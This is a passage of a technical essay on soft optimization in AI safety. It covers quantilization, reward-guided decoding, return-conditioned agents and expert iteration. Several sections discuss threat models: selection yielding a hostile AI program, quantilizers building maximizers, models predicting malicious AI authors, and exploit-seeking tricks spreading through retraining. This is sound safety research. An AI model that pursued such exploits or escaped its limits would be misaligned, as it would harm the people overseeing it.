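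One reply to the essay describes the statistical trade-off as fairly unimportant and raises a bigger concern, that the training distribution itself may be unsafe. This fits the theorem about imitators and the results on adversarial prompts, since a small factor doesn't help much when the base distribution is already bad.

Another reply objects that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agrees that useful limits may not exist. Strictly, Taylor's proof only needs the *average* cost under the base distribution to be finite, though a designer also needs to know roughly what it is. The objection still matters in practice because, if costs can be arbitrarily large, a sample of ordinary outputs is a poor guide to the average. One output too rare to appear in the sample could account for most of it.

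A third reader suggests asking the model only for the work of a fairly good biologist, and retraining it on its own outputs so that the standard for "fairly good" gradually rises. Jermyn thinks this is better than asking directly for superhuman work, but he isn't very reassured, because he can imagine a continuous path from an average person to a dangerous model.

Taylor proposed a way around the trade-off, called targeted impact. As MIRI describes it, the designer requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. Jermyn could not see how this differs from ordinary quantilization, because the procedure appears to be the same.

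### Many small selections

Taylor showed with an example that quantilizing two decisions separately differs from quantilizing them together. In each of two games, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8.

| Method | Numbers it can choose | Average total earned | Largest possible cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
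| Quantilize the pair | any pair adding up to at least 1.5 | 1.67 | 8 |
| Quantilize each game | both numbers at least 0.875 | 1.875 | 64 |

Suppose the hidden cost falls only on pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution picks such a pair with probability 1/64. Quantilizing the pair raises the probability to 1/8, a factor of 8, while quantilizing each game separately raises it to 1, a factor of 64. If the hidden cost were instead a sum of separate costs for the two games, both methods would keep the expected cost within 8 times that of the base distribution.

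Taylor gives an example in which costs don't add up in this way. A trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Somewhere else, a computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the record is the code of a hostile AI, the computer runs that AI. A system that made exactly those trades would only double the probability of each decision, from 1/2 to 1. Anyone who assumed that costs add up would therefore judge it at most twice as costly as random trading, even though it raised the probability of the whole sequence from 2^−1,000,000 to 1. Taylor's point is that the assumption would permit such a sequence, though she doesn't think that quantilizing each trade on its own would produce one.

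Language models face the same choice whenever they write in steps. Suppose an answer has 50 steps and a decoder can afford to draw 200. It can write four whole answers and keep the best, or draw four candidates for every step and keep the best each time:

| | Best of 4 whole answers | Best of 4 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn | 200 | 200 |
| Ratio bound | 4 | 4^50, about 10^30 |
| KL divergence, at most | 0.64 nats | 32 nats |
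| Average total score | 27 | 40 |

The last row assumes that each step adds its rank, from 0 to 1, to the score, independently of the other steps, so a plain sample scores 25 on average. Designers want to select at every step because this scores far higher for the same amount of computation.

As an example of what the larger bound permits, suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices at ten different steps, and the model makes each choice 10% of the time. A plain sample contains all ten with a probability of one in ten billion. Choosing among four whole answers raises that to at most four in ten billion. Choosing among four candidates at every step makes each of those choices 34% likely if the scorer always ranks them highest, so the disaster happens about once in 43,000 answers.

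Many harms don't depend on such a combination. If the harm lies in a single step, and the earlier selections don't make the model more likely to generate that step, selecting at every step raises its probability at most fourfold. Similarly, using best-of-10 in each of a million unrelated conversations causes at most ten times as much expected harm in total as sampling once in each, as long as harm in one doesn't depend on what happened in the others. This reasoning is harder to apply to a long task carried out by one system, because each step becomes part of the text on which the next one depends.

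An exact compromise between the two methods exists for small environments with known rules. Suppose the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for the states that a system visits. The policy with the best guarantee then maximizes the average reward minus a constant times the largest factor by which it increases the time spent in any state. A computer can find this policy efficiently when it can list all the states, but a conversation has far too many possible states to list.

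### When the output is another system

Some outputs, such as a program that trades shares or a plan for training a new model, result in systems that make their own choices. Demski and Garrabrant object that quantilization doesn't seem likely to "tile", meaning that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents.

A quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if its base distribution rarely does. Whether a language model meets that condition depends on the request. Few people asked to plan a charity dinner would design a maximizer, so even best-of-1000 would rarely suggest one. But a programmer asked for share-trading software may well write a program that searches for the most profitable trades. If nine in ten of the model's programs do that, the bound allows best-of-2 to produce one every time. Such a program chooses its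 trades without drawing from a human-like base distribution, so the original guarantee doesn't limit how far its choices depart from what people would do.

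## Steering generation with a reward model or classifier

Selecting at every step requires a score for unfinished text. In the 50-step example, each step added its own amount to the total, but most scorers rate finished texts. An answer that starts badly can still end well, so the decoder must predict how the finished text will score.

Bayes' rule shows how to use such a forecast. If the finished text should have some attribute, such as politeness, then

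p(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ p(token | text so far) × p(attribute | text so far, token)

The first factor comes from the language model. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if the model adds this token and then continues as usual.

Suppose a bus company reviews the Saturday answers. It approves "Take the bus" every time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. An answer that begins with "Take" then has a 62% chance of approval, and one that begins with "Stay" has a 25% chance. Multiplying these chances by the model's probabilities for the two words, 0.55 and 0.45, and rescaling raises "Take" from 55% to 75%. After "Take the", the same calculation gives "bus" a 79% chance, so the decoder outputs "Take the bus" 60% of the time. Sampling answers from the unsteered model and discarding those the company rejects would produce the same 60%. But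 if the company approved only one answer in 100,000, that method would need about 100,000 draws for each approved answer, while steering would need one.

### Early classifier-guided decoders

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, the first of these methods to become well known. PPLM changes the network's internal state instead of adjusting the probabilities directly. It attaches a small classifier to the hidden activations, the intermediate numbers from which the network computes its next-token scores. At each step, it works out which small change to the activations would make the desired attribute more likely, applies that change, and recomputes the scores. The classifier can be a single layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model.

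*GeDi* (2020) uses a second language model as the classifier, trained to write text that matches a label such as "positive" or "negative". By Bayes' rule, a passage that is more probable under "positive" than under "negative" is more likely to be positive. One run of the network gives this comparison for every candidate token. Models trained only to write tend to be mediocre classifiers, so the training also rewards correct classification.

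Yang and Klein (*FUDGE*, 2021) apply the formula above almost exactly as written. They cut labelled texts off at every point and train a classifier to predict the finished text's label from each fragment. For each of the 200 most probable next tokens, the decoder multiplies the language model's probability by the classifier's, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

FUDGE's hardest test was to complete rhyming couplets from the first lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets. The second line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence, and a separate classifier predicted each property. A rule-based checker passed 44% of FUDGE's results, 21% of those from a model fine-tuned for the task, and none from PPLM or the unguided model. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, which suggests that the checker was too strict. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth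 syllable. After seven syllables the decoder could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. Scoring only the text so far would have given no reason to favour "pretty".

*DExperts* (2021) replaces the classifier with two language models, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. The decoder raises a token's score if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and lowers the score if the expert gives it a lower probability. This takes two to three times as long as ordinary decoding. DExperts and GeDi were both about 100 times faster than PPLM.

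### The value of an unfinished text

A reward model gives each text a numerical reward instead of a probability. The usual target is then the tilted distribution, in which each text's probability is proportional to its base probability × exp(reward / β).

Faria and Smith (2025) describe this in *Sample, Don't Search* as Bayes' rule again, where exp(reward / β) is proportional to the chance that a person would prefer the text. If the bus earns a reward of 1, the other answers earn 0, and exp(1/β) is 4, the target is the same as in the bus company example: 60% for the bus, 25% for staying home and 15% for the train.

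The forecast that makes step-by-step steering hit this target exactly follows from the definition:

1. The target probability of an opening is the sum over all its endings. That equals the opening's base probability times the average of exp(reward / β) over the endings the base model would write, divided by a constant.
2. The target probability of the next token is the ratio of two such sums, one with the token added and one without.
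3. Define the value of an opening as V = β × ln(average of exp(reward / β) over its endings). The ratio becomes

   base probability of the token × exp((V with the token − V without it) / β)

4. Multiply these steps along a whole text. Every V cancels except the first and the last, and the last is the reward of the finished text. The product is the base probability times exp((reward − V of the prompt) / β), which is the target.

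The cancellation also limits how much steering can raise a text's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, no text becomes more than exp(1/β) times as probable, however many steps it has. Choosing the best of four candidates at each of 50 steps allowed a factor of 4^50, but the effect of selecting at every step need not compound if the values are exact.

In practice, decoders rate unfinished texts in several ways. The table shows what four of them do to the Saturday answers, using the same formula and the true reward at the last step:

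| Rating of "Take" | Value | Chance of "Take" | Chance of "Take the bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the unfinished text, assumed to be 0 | 0 | 55% | 44% |
| Average reward of its endings | 0.49 | 71% | 56% |
| V, as defined above | 0.65 | 75% | 60% |
| Reward of its best ending | 1 | 83% | 66% |

The average is too low because it assumes the base model will write the rest unaided. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that V equals the highest achievable value of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the remaining text, so V accounts for later steering. The gap is small in the Saturday example but can be large. If one ending in a hundred earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and exp(1/β) is 1,000, the exact rule multiplies the opening's weight by about 11, while using the average multiplies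 it by only 1.07. A decoder that uses the average will hardly ever choose that opening.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes rating an opening by the highest-reward ending it could lead to, and trains a reward model to produce that rating. This suits a search for the highest reward, but it gives an opening full credit for an ending that the language model would almost never write.

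An ordinary reward model is trained on complete answers, so applying it to unfinished text is the least principled choice. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model on partial texts so that its scores stay consistent as a text grows. A full-text reward model serves as a reference to keep the new model close to human preferences. The training gives short openings less weight because they are harder to judge.

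For mathematics and other questions with right answers, the natural rating is the chance that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that nobody observes this chance directly, so training has to estimate it from a finite number of sampled continuations. If the true chance is 50%, two or fewer of eight continuations will be correct about 14% of the time, which makes a sound line of reasoning look poor.

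### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the average reward. They train a "prefix scorer" to predict it, either from the rewards of finished samples or by requiring each opening's score to equal the average score of its one-token extensions. They prove that their decoder is optimal for an objective that balances reward against divergence one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether optimizing each token this way corresponds to any natural target for whole texts. But the average doesn't depend on β, so users can change the strength of steering without retraining the scorer.

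The decoder can also use the prefix scorer to choose between blocks of text. It samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. When the reward was the length of the reply, this method with K = 6 matched best-of-50 on both length and KL divergence. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing between blocks did clearly better than steering token by token but worse than best-of-n. The prefix scorers also agreed with human choices between finished answers less often than the reward model did, 63% of the time against 71%.

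Picking the highest-scoring block at each step lets changes in probability compound across blocks, which exact values avoid. With K = 6, selection over ten blocks can make a text up to 6^10 (about 60 million) times as probable, although the KL divergence stays below 9.6 nats.

### Small errors in a long text

Small errors in a guide can move the distribution of long texts far from the target. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with a target that forbids c. An exact guide would produce a and b equally often. Suppose the guide rates every text ending in a 10% too high. The decoder then writes a 52.4% of the time. The difference is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 the decoder writes about 5,240 a's where the target would give 5,000, plus or minus about 50, and the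 two distributions barely overlap. No output contains a c, so checking the finished texts one by one would not reveal the error.

In another example, the guide rates each token correctly, but one token late. All candidates for the next token therefore get the same rating, and the decoder just samples from the base model. The late rating could still show that the previous token was a mistake, which suggests letting the decoder delete tokens.

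VGB walks randomly around the tree of partial texts. At each step, it stays put half the time, which makes the walk settle down. Otherwise, it either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the guide's value for the longer text, and the weight for deleting is the guide's value for the current text. These weights balance, so in the long run the walk visits each finished text in proportion to its base probability times its true score, even if the guide misjudges partial texts. Bounded errors in the guide only make the walk slower. The running time grows with the cube of the text's length, or the square in an improved version.

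Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with token-by-token steering by having a model with half a billion parameters write Python test cases. VGB came closer to the correct spread of lengths, with an error of 70 against 92 for token-by-token steering, and the two methods did about equally well on the spread of test types. In the letter example with a trained guide, VGB's advantage grew with the length of the text.

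Monte Carlo tree search, used in programs that play Go, searches the same tree for high-reward text. It repeatedly follows promising or little-explored branches to a new partial text, estimates that text's value, and updates the average values of the branches it followed. Zhao and colleagues mention versions guided by a classifier and by the value network left over from training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the search keeps returning to the branches that look best, it also tends to find text whose value the network overestimates. Rohatgi and colleagues favour sampling partly for this reason, citing evidence that it is more robust to errors in the guide. Mudgal and colleagues look only one step ahead because deeper searches with large models require too much computation.

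### Weighting many partial texts

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo corrects the guide without going backwards. A "twist" is an estimate of the average of exp(reward / β) over an opening's endings, so the exact twist is exp(V / β). Zhao and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Extend each of K partial texts by one token.
2. Weight each text by its new twist divided by its old one, with a correction if the token didn't come from the base model.
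3. Redraw K texts from the collection according to weight, much as Power-SMC does.
4. At the last token, use the true exp(reward / β) in place of the new twist.

Of 100 partial texts on Saturday, about 55 begin with "Take". The exact twists are 2.47 for "Take" and 1 for "Stay", so after the first redraw about 75 begin with "Take". The last step leaves about 60 copies of "Take the bus". If the twist for "Take" were 1.97, the value the average reward implies, only about 71 would begin with "Take" after the first redraw. But the last weight divides by the same 1.97, so about 60% of the texts would still end up as "Take the bus". With enough partial texts, a poor twist wastes computation but does not reduce accuracy.

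Zhao and colleagues used this method to find rare bad behaviour. They had a tiny model generate stories and looked for ones that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such stories can take hundreds of thousands of plain samples. With learned twists, the method sampled almost exactly from the target distribution. When it used the twists to choose tokens as well as for weighting, it needed orders of magnitude fewer partial texts, and redrawing them then made no difference.

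They also measured how far single samples steered only by the twists were from a target distribution. For one-star product reviews, the best twists came within 0.55 nats, compared with 1.04 for a model trained with PPO. For filling in a missing passage, the best twists were 20 nats away, compared with 13 for a model trained directly on examples from the target.

### Scoring only finished texts

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, needs no forecast. It uses the same Metropolis–Hastings algorithm as power sampling, with the tilted distribution as its target. The base model rewrites a complete answer from a random position, and the chance of accepting the new version is

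exp((new reward − old reward) / β) × old length / new length

capped at 1. Because the rewrite comes from the base model, the base probabilities cancel, so QAlign works with commercial models that reveal only their text. On Saturday, it always accepts a change from "train" to "bus" and accepts the reverse a quarter of the time.

More computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, whereas increasing n in best-of-n keeps moving the outputs further from the model. Faria and Smith compared the two with 1,024 answers per question, using the open model Tülu 3 8B and a general-purpose reward model. They chose QAlign's final answer by a vote among its samples, or by minimum Bayes risk decoding for open-ended tasks. QAlign averaged 67.1% over five tests, compared with 62.3% for a plain vote, 59.2% for a vote weighted by exp(reward / β) and 53.5% for best-of-n.

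The comparison with best-of-n is a little unfair, because a smaller n might have done better. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it has the same target. Most of its deficit to QAlign comes from one instruction-following test, where it scored 49.5% and QAlign scored 75.4%. On the other four tests, QAlign leads by about 3 points on average. In a separate experiment, the reward model was less reliable on altered school mathematics problems, and QAlign only matched a plain vote.

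### Whose ordering the output follows

Under the exact target, the odds between two texts have two parts:

ln(odds) = ln(ratio of base probabilities) + (difference in reward) / β

The bus is 2.4 times as likely as staying home, with the base model contributing a factor of 0.6 and the scorer a factor of 4. Staying home is still more likely than the train, by 45 to 28, entirely because of the base model, since the scorer rates the two equally. Changing β separates the two contributions to the log odds, because the scorer's is proportional to 1/β and the base model's stays fixed.

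A prefix scorer can also steer a language model it was not trained with. Mudgal and colleagues kept the same scorer but replaced the language model with a larger one, and the results were about as good as best-of-n. Because the scorer's ranking predicts what a different model will output under steering, it is a good candidate for explaining the selection.

The base model still limits what the scorer can achieve. If the base model gave the bus a probability of 0.1%, the target at the same β would give it only 0.4%, even though the scorer ranks the bus first. The bus would become the most likely answer only with a much smaller β.

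The term "outside scorer" can be misleading. Mudgal and colleagues made their prefix scorers by further training the same model that wrote the text, and Faria and Smith did the same for their mathematics reward model. These scorers have their own weights and learned from rewards or comparisons how to rank texts, but much of what they use to judge a text comes from the model that wrote it.

*PREADD* (2023) removes even the separate weights. It runs one network twice, with and without an extra instruction in front of the text, and computes for each token

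d = ln p(token | instruction, text so far) − ln p(token | text so far)

The decoder adds α × d to each token's log-probability without the instruction, where d is the change the instruction makes to that log-probability. With α = 0 the instruction has no effect, and α = 1 is ordinary prompting. Larger values exaggerate the effect, and negative values steer the text away from the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the sum of d over a whole text measures how much more likely that text makes the instruction, so the network is acting as a classifier of its own output.

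Suppose that after "Take the", an instruction to recommend something cheap raises the probability of "bus" from 49% to 70%. With α = 2, the probability is 85%, and with α = −1 it is 28%. The network's weights and its measure of how well each word fits the instruction are the same in both cases. The sign of α, which a person chooses, determines whether a good fit raises or lowers a word's probability.

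## Asking the model for a high-scoring outcome

A developer can put the desired result into the input and sample normally, instead of exaggerating an instruction's effect as PREADD does. This requires a model trained on examples labelled with how well they turned out.

Suppose the bus company from the previous section labeled a large collection of Saturday answers "approved" or "rejected", and a model was trained to write answers that match a given label. Given "approved", the model outputs "Take the bus" 60% of the time, as the steered decoder did. But the decoder now uses plain sampling and no scorer, because the network's predictions already include the calculation that steering did at every token.

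### Returns as instructions

Researchers developed this method for agents that play games or control robots. An agent's return is the total reward it gets in one complete run of a task, called an episode. Most reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase this return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead gives the network the return as an input and trains it to output the actions that led to that return. The inputs work as commands, such as to get a certain reward within a certain time. Any stretch of past behaviour is a correct example of how to get the reward it got, so a single episode of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples.

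Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to a fixed collection of recorded episodes, using the type of network behind most language models:

1. Write each episode as a sequence that repeats three items: the return still to come, the situation, and the action taken.
2. Train the network to predict each action from everything before it, much as a language model predicts tokens.
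3. To use the network, enter a high target return and the starting situation, and carry out the action it predicts.
4. Subtract the reward received from the target, and repeat.

The model can perform far better than the examples it was trained on. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door two rooms later. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a network that imitated the same episodes without return labels.

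Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write out what such a network learns if it has unlimited data:

p(action | situation, return) = p(action | situation) × p(return | situation, action) / p(return | situation)

The first factor is how often the recorded agents took the action, and the rest is how much the action changed the chance of the return. Classifier guidance uses Bayes' rule in the same way. No step compares the possible actions or looks for the best one. The actions still look chosen, because an action that never led to the requested return gets a probability of zero.

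### A quantilizer over episodes

Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* connects this method to quantilization. If the agent's actions fully determine what happens, a model asked for a return of at least some threshold samples from the base distribution with the episodes below that threshold removed. If a share q of the base distribution's episodes reach the threshold, the model is a q-quantilizer that ranks whole episodes by return, so Taylor's cost guarantee applies.

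The guarantee holds even though the model picks one action at a time. In Taylor's two games of naming a number between 0 and 1, one random pair in eight adds up to at least 1.5. A model asked for that total favours high first numbers, then picks any second number that brings the total to at least 1.5. It names a first number near 0.9 with 3.2 times the base probability. The second number must then be at least 0.6, which multiplies the probability of each allowed number by 2.5. The product of the two factors is 8, or 1/q. For a first number near 0.6, the factors are 0.8 and 10, and the product is again 8. Quantilizing each game separately allowed a factor of 64.

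The conditioned model needs only one attempt because it learns to produce high-return outcomes during training, instead of relying on selection among several attempts. The training data therefore has to contain enough high-return episodes to learn from.

A simpler approximation is to discard the low-return episodes before training and imitate the rest, as Carey did in his three games. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, with all the reward moved to the end of each episode. Imitating the top 10% of episodes scored 78.2 on average, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and did better on seven of the nine datasets. They argue that when reward comes only at the end, the return label does little more than mark which episodes are good.

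The label is more useful when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models on 1% of the recorded play of an agent learning the Atari game Breakout. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, and a model that imitated only the top 10% of that data scored 28.5. Poor episodes contain information about how the game works, which filtering discards.

### When a high return was luck

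Suppose half the recorded agents play safe and get 5 for certain. The other half gamble, getting 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Every episode with a return of 10 is a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles:

| Return requested | Chance of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 50% | 3.0 |
| Exactly 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| At least 5 | 9% | 4.6 |
| Exactly 5 | 0% | 5.0 |

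Asking for the highest return gives the worst result on average. The person wanted to know which action earns the most on average, but the model predicts what an agent that earned 10 had done. More data wouldn't help, because the prediction is already correct, since an agent that earned 10 must have gambled.

Luck can also break the safety guarantee. Suppose a courier earns a reward of 1 for each on-time delivery. On 99 trips in 100, the road stays clear and every driver is on time. On the other trip, a traffic jam forms after departure, and only the one driver in a thousand who speeds along the hard shoulder arrives on time. Just over 99% of trips succeed, so a quantilizer over episodes would make no episode more than about 1.01 times as probable as it was for the drivers. The distribution of on-time trips contains almost no jams, but the model can't control the traffic, so it still meets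 a jam on one trip in 100. If asked for an on-time delivery, it takes the hard shoulder in *every* jam, a thousand times as often as the drivers did.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that a conditioned model can reliably achieve a result if and only if the result carries no information about the environment's luck. This means that knowing the result in advance doesn't change the predictions of what the environment will do after each action. A return of 10 fails this test because the gamble paid off in every episode that got 10.

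Their repair, called ESPER, changes the labels:

1. Sort the episodes into clusters, and train the sorting so that an episode's cluster helps to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses.
2. Label each episode with the average return of its cluster.
3. Train the model on these labels as before.

In the example, all the gambles are in one cluster with the label 1, whether they won or lost, and the safe episodes get the label 5. No episode has the label 10, so asking for the highest label leads to safe play. Schmidhuber's paper had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments.

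Paster and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer and ESPER on games of chance, on a scale where 1 is the best possible average. In a small gambling task, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1. In the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81, and giving the Decision Transformer 20 times as much data did not help. In Connect Four against an opponent that makes random mistakes, the Decision Transformer scored 0.80 and ESPER scored 0.99, but Paster and colleagues also report 0.2 for the Decision Transformer, so the size of that gap is unclear. ESPER has to learn to predict the environment reasonably well, and its results can vary with how the clustering turns out.

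### Conditions for getting what was requested

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average return falls short of the request. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step,

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where α is the probability of the requested return in the data, ε is the largest chance that any step turns out differently from usual, and H is the number of steps. If ε is zero, the model achieves exactly what was requested, provided that the data contains it and the target falls by each reward received. In the gambling example, rescaled so that 10 becomes 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The limit is then 2.2, which rules out nothing because the return can't exceed 1.

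Choosing a better target doesn't always help. In another of their examples, an episode can only succeed or fail. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad action 10% of the time, but the recorded agents take the good action only 10% of the time and the bad action the other 90%. Each action then accounts for half of all successes, so a model asked for success picks the good action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Plain imitation succeeds 18% of the time, and always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

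Even when luck plays no part, the method can't in general combine parts of different episodes. Suppose some travellers start at A, pass through B and take a wrong turning, while others start at C, pass through B and reach the goal. The model has no successful journey from A to imitate. Dynamic programming, which values each place by what can be reached from it, would find the route from A through B to the goal. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, methods based on dynamic programming did much better in mazes that require such combinations, but the Decision Transformer outperformed them on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, all of fairly high quality.

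### Asking for more than anyone achieved

Schmidhuber's paper suggests asking for as much as twice the highest reward so far. If no episode in the data reached the requested return, the formula above divides zero by zero, so the data doesn't determine the result, which depends on how the network generalizes.

The model sometimes generalizes well to returns higher than any in the data. Chen and colleagues obtained such returns on the Atari game Seaquest by asking for them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that targets above the returns in the data generally worked better in its experiments with a learned model of the environment.

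*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) reports less encouraging results for RvS, a simpler network whose only inputs are the current situation and the requested return. Its performance rose with the requested return up to about the highest return in the data. Beyond that, performance could drop sharply, especially when most of the recorded episodes were poor. The Decision Transformer's performance held up, apparently because it can ignore a return that was not in its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues combined each return and situation into a single input, so that the Decision Transformer could no longer ignore the return, its performance also fell.

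The repair gives high-return episodes more weight and trains RvS to keep the same actions when the requested return is higher than any in the data. Together, these changes raised RvS's average performance by 18%, and the weighting alone raised the Decision Transformer's by 8%. The repair prevents the collapse but doesn't make the network achieve the higher return.

A request can also become impossible partway through an episode. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) gives the example of asking for a return of 20 in Pong after losing 19 points. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model asked for a high score within a safety limit can miss the score and break the limit if few recorded episodes are both safe and high-scoring.

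### Raising the target over time

One way past the limits of the data is to let the model act, add its episodes to the training data and train again. Sam Marks's essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares three kinds of target for this process:

- a fixed return, which resembles satisficing
- a high percentile of recent returns, such as the top 5%, which resembles quantilization and rises as performance improves
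- a return drawn at random with extra weight on high values, in proportion to exp(return), which gives the tilted distribution from the previous sections

Marks prefers the second. The third makes him more nervous, because a high enough return can make even a very unusual episode likely.

He hopes that human episodes reflect values the score leaves out. If people never knock over vases in those episodes, the model probably won't either, even where doing so would raise the score. He also expects any harmful trick the model discovers to spread slowly enough for people to intervene. Suppose the training data holds the last 10,000 episodes, and one of them used a trick to get an enormous score. That episode is only one of the 500 in the top 5%, so a model that always used the trick would predict the other 499 badly.

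The trick could still spread in only a few rounds. If the model reproduces the top 5% exactly and the trick always scores in that group, about 20 of the next 10,000 episodes use it, then 400, then 8,000, then all of them. Each round multiplies the trick's share by up to 20, which is 1/q for the top 5%. Marks suggests keeping a fixed proportion of human episodes in the data. At his example of 50%, the factor is still 10.

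### Asking for an excellent author

Most text on the internet has no score, but a prompt can imply one. Introducing a proof as the work of an excellent mathematician makes a good proof more likely if such introductions usually came before good proofs in the training data.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this could go. It treats a language model as a model of the world that gets information only through a "camera", the process that turns events into internet text and then into training data. A prompt specifies words that the camera has recorded, and the model infers what probably produced them and predicts what the camera would record next. In the paper's example, the prompt is news that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family, while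 one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

They hope people can get advanced research by describing a situation likely to produce it. For example, a prompt could show a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the outcome a year later. They also expect a system that only predicts to be easier to train than one with a more complicated goal. They call this approach "the safest known way of eliciting human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from such models.

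The main danger they describe is that the model may predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malicious one, without the user realizing it. A request for extraordinary work makes this more likely. Suppose AI systems wrote one in a thousand of the papers a model might see. If the prompt implies a standard met by one in ten human papers and half of AI papers, the chance that an AI wrote the paper is about 0.5%. If the standard is met by only one in 100,000 human papers but one in ten AI papers, the chance is about 91%.

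Hubinger and colleagues propose writing prompts that make the model more likely to predict text by a human author. But a prompt can only specify what would appear in the recorded data, and a name or web address in a document could be false. They also aren't sure that models trained further on human feedback can still be understood as predictors.

The luck problem can also affect prompts about success. The investors who made the most money last year probably include many who took large risks and won. A model asked for such an investor's advice may therefore recommend large risks, just as the model asked for 10 always gambles.

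### Whether a request is a preference

Paster and colleagues' ESPER model could win or lose at Connect Four almost perfectly, depending on the target it received. Ranking wins above losses predicts its moves under one target, and the reverse ranking predicts them under the other, even though the weights are the same. Whoever sets the target therefore determines the ranking. The network contributes what it has learned about which actions lead to which results, along with the habits of the agents it learned from.

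Those habits keep the request from working like a utility function. A system that chose actions by their chance of success would always take the one that succeeds 90% of the time. The conditioned model takes it only half the time because the recorded agents rarely did. The request can also differ from what the person wants. Someone who asks for 10 presumably wants money but would earn more by asking for 5.

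When a prompt describes an author, the output may reflect some of that author's preferences. If a user asks a model to write as an excellent researcher and it recommends one experiment over another, the ranking comes from the model's prediction of what that researcher would recommend.

It is less clear whether the network could come to pursue the requested return as a goal of its own. A reader of Marks's essay argued that a single episode with a score of 10,000, after ordinary scores of around 100, could immediately change a capable model's behaviour, because the model would learn that far higher returns were possible and aim for them. Marks replied that the reader was describing a model trained to obtain a given return, whereas this training produces one that behaves as in past episodes with that return.

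These two descriptions predict different behaviour when a new way to get the return appears. Another reader suggested testing this in the computer game NetHack by adding exploits the real game doesn't have and measuring how often a model trained on games played by humans finds and uses them. Frequent use would be some evidence that the model pursues the return, although it could also have learned from human players to look for exploits.

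## Training selection into the weights

Adding a model's best episodes to its training data, as Marks proposed for game-playing agents, makes selection permanent. After training, the model produces on its first attempt what used to take many attempts and a scorer. Developers of language models do this by selecting among a model's outputs, training the model on the selected ones, and repeating the process with the new model.

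### Origins in board games

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced this loop in 2017 as expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. The expert is a tree search that examines many continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's choice from the position alone. A better apprentice guides the search to better moves, which become the next training examples.

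DeepMind's AlphaZero used a similar loop to learn Go, chess and shogi without any human games:

1. For each position, the network computes a probability for every legal move and a forecast of who will win.
2. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. The moves it explores most are usually better than the network's first guesses.
3. The program plays against itself, favouring the moves that the search explored most.
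4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's results, and its forecasts closer to the results of the games.
5. The loop starts again with the new network.

The final score in AlphaZero's training is never wrong, because the rules of the game determine who won. Scores for a language model's answers are almost as reliable when a program can check them, as in much of mathematics and programming. The developer samples many solutions to each problem, trains the model on the ones that pass, and repeats. For most other requests, a reward model scores the answers, and it makes mistakes.

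### Imitating best-of-n

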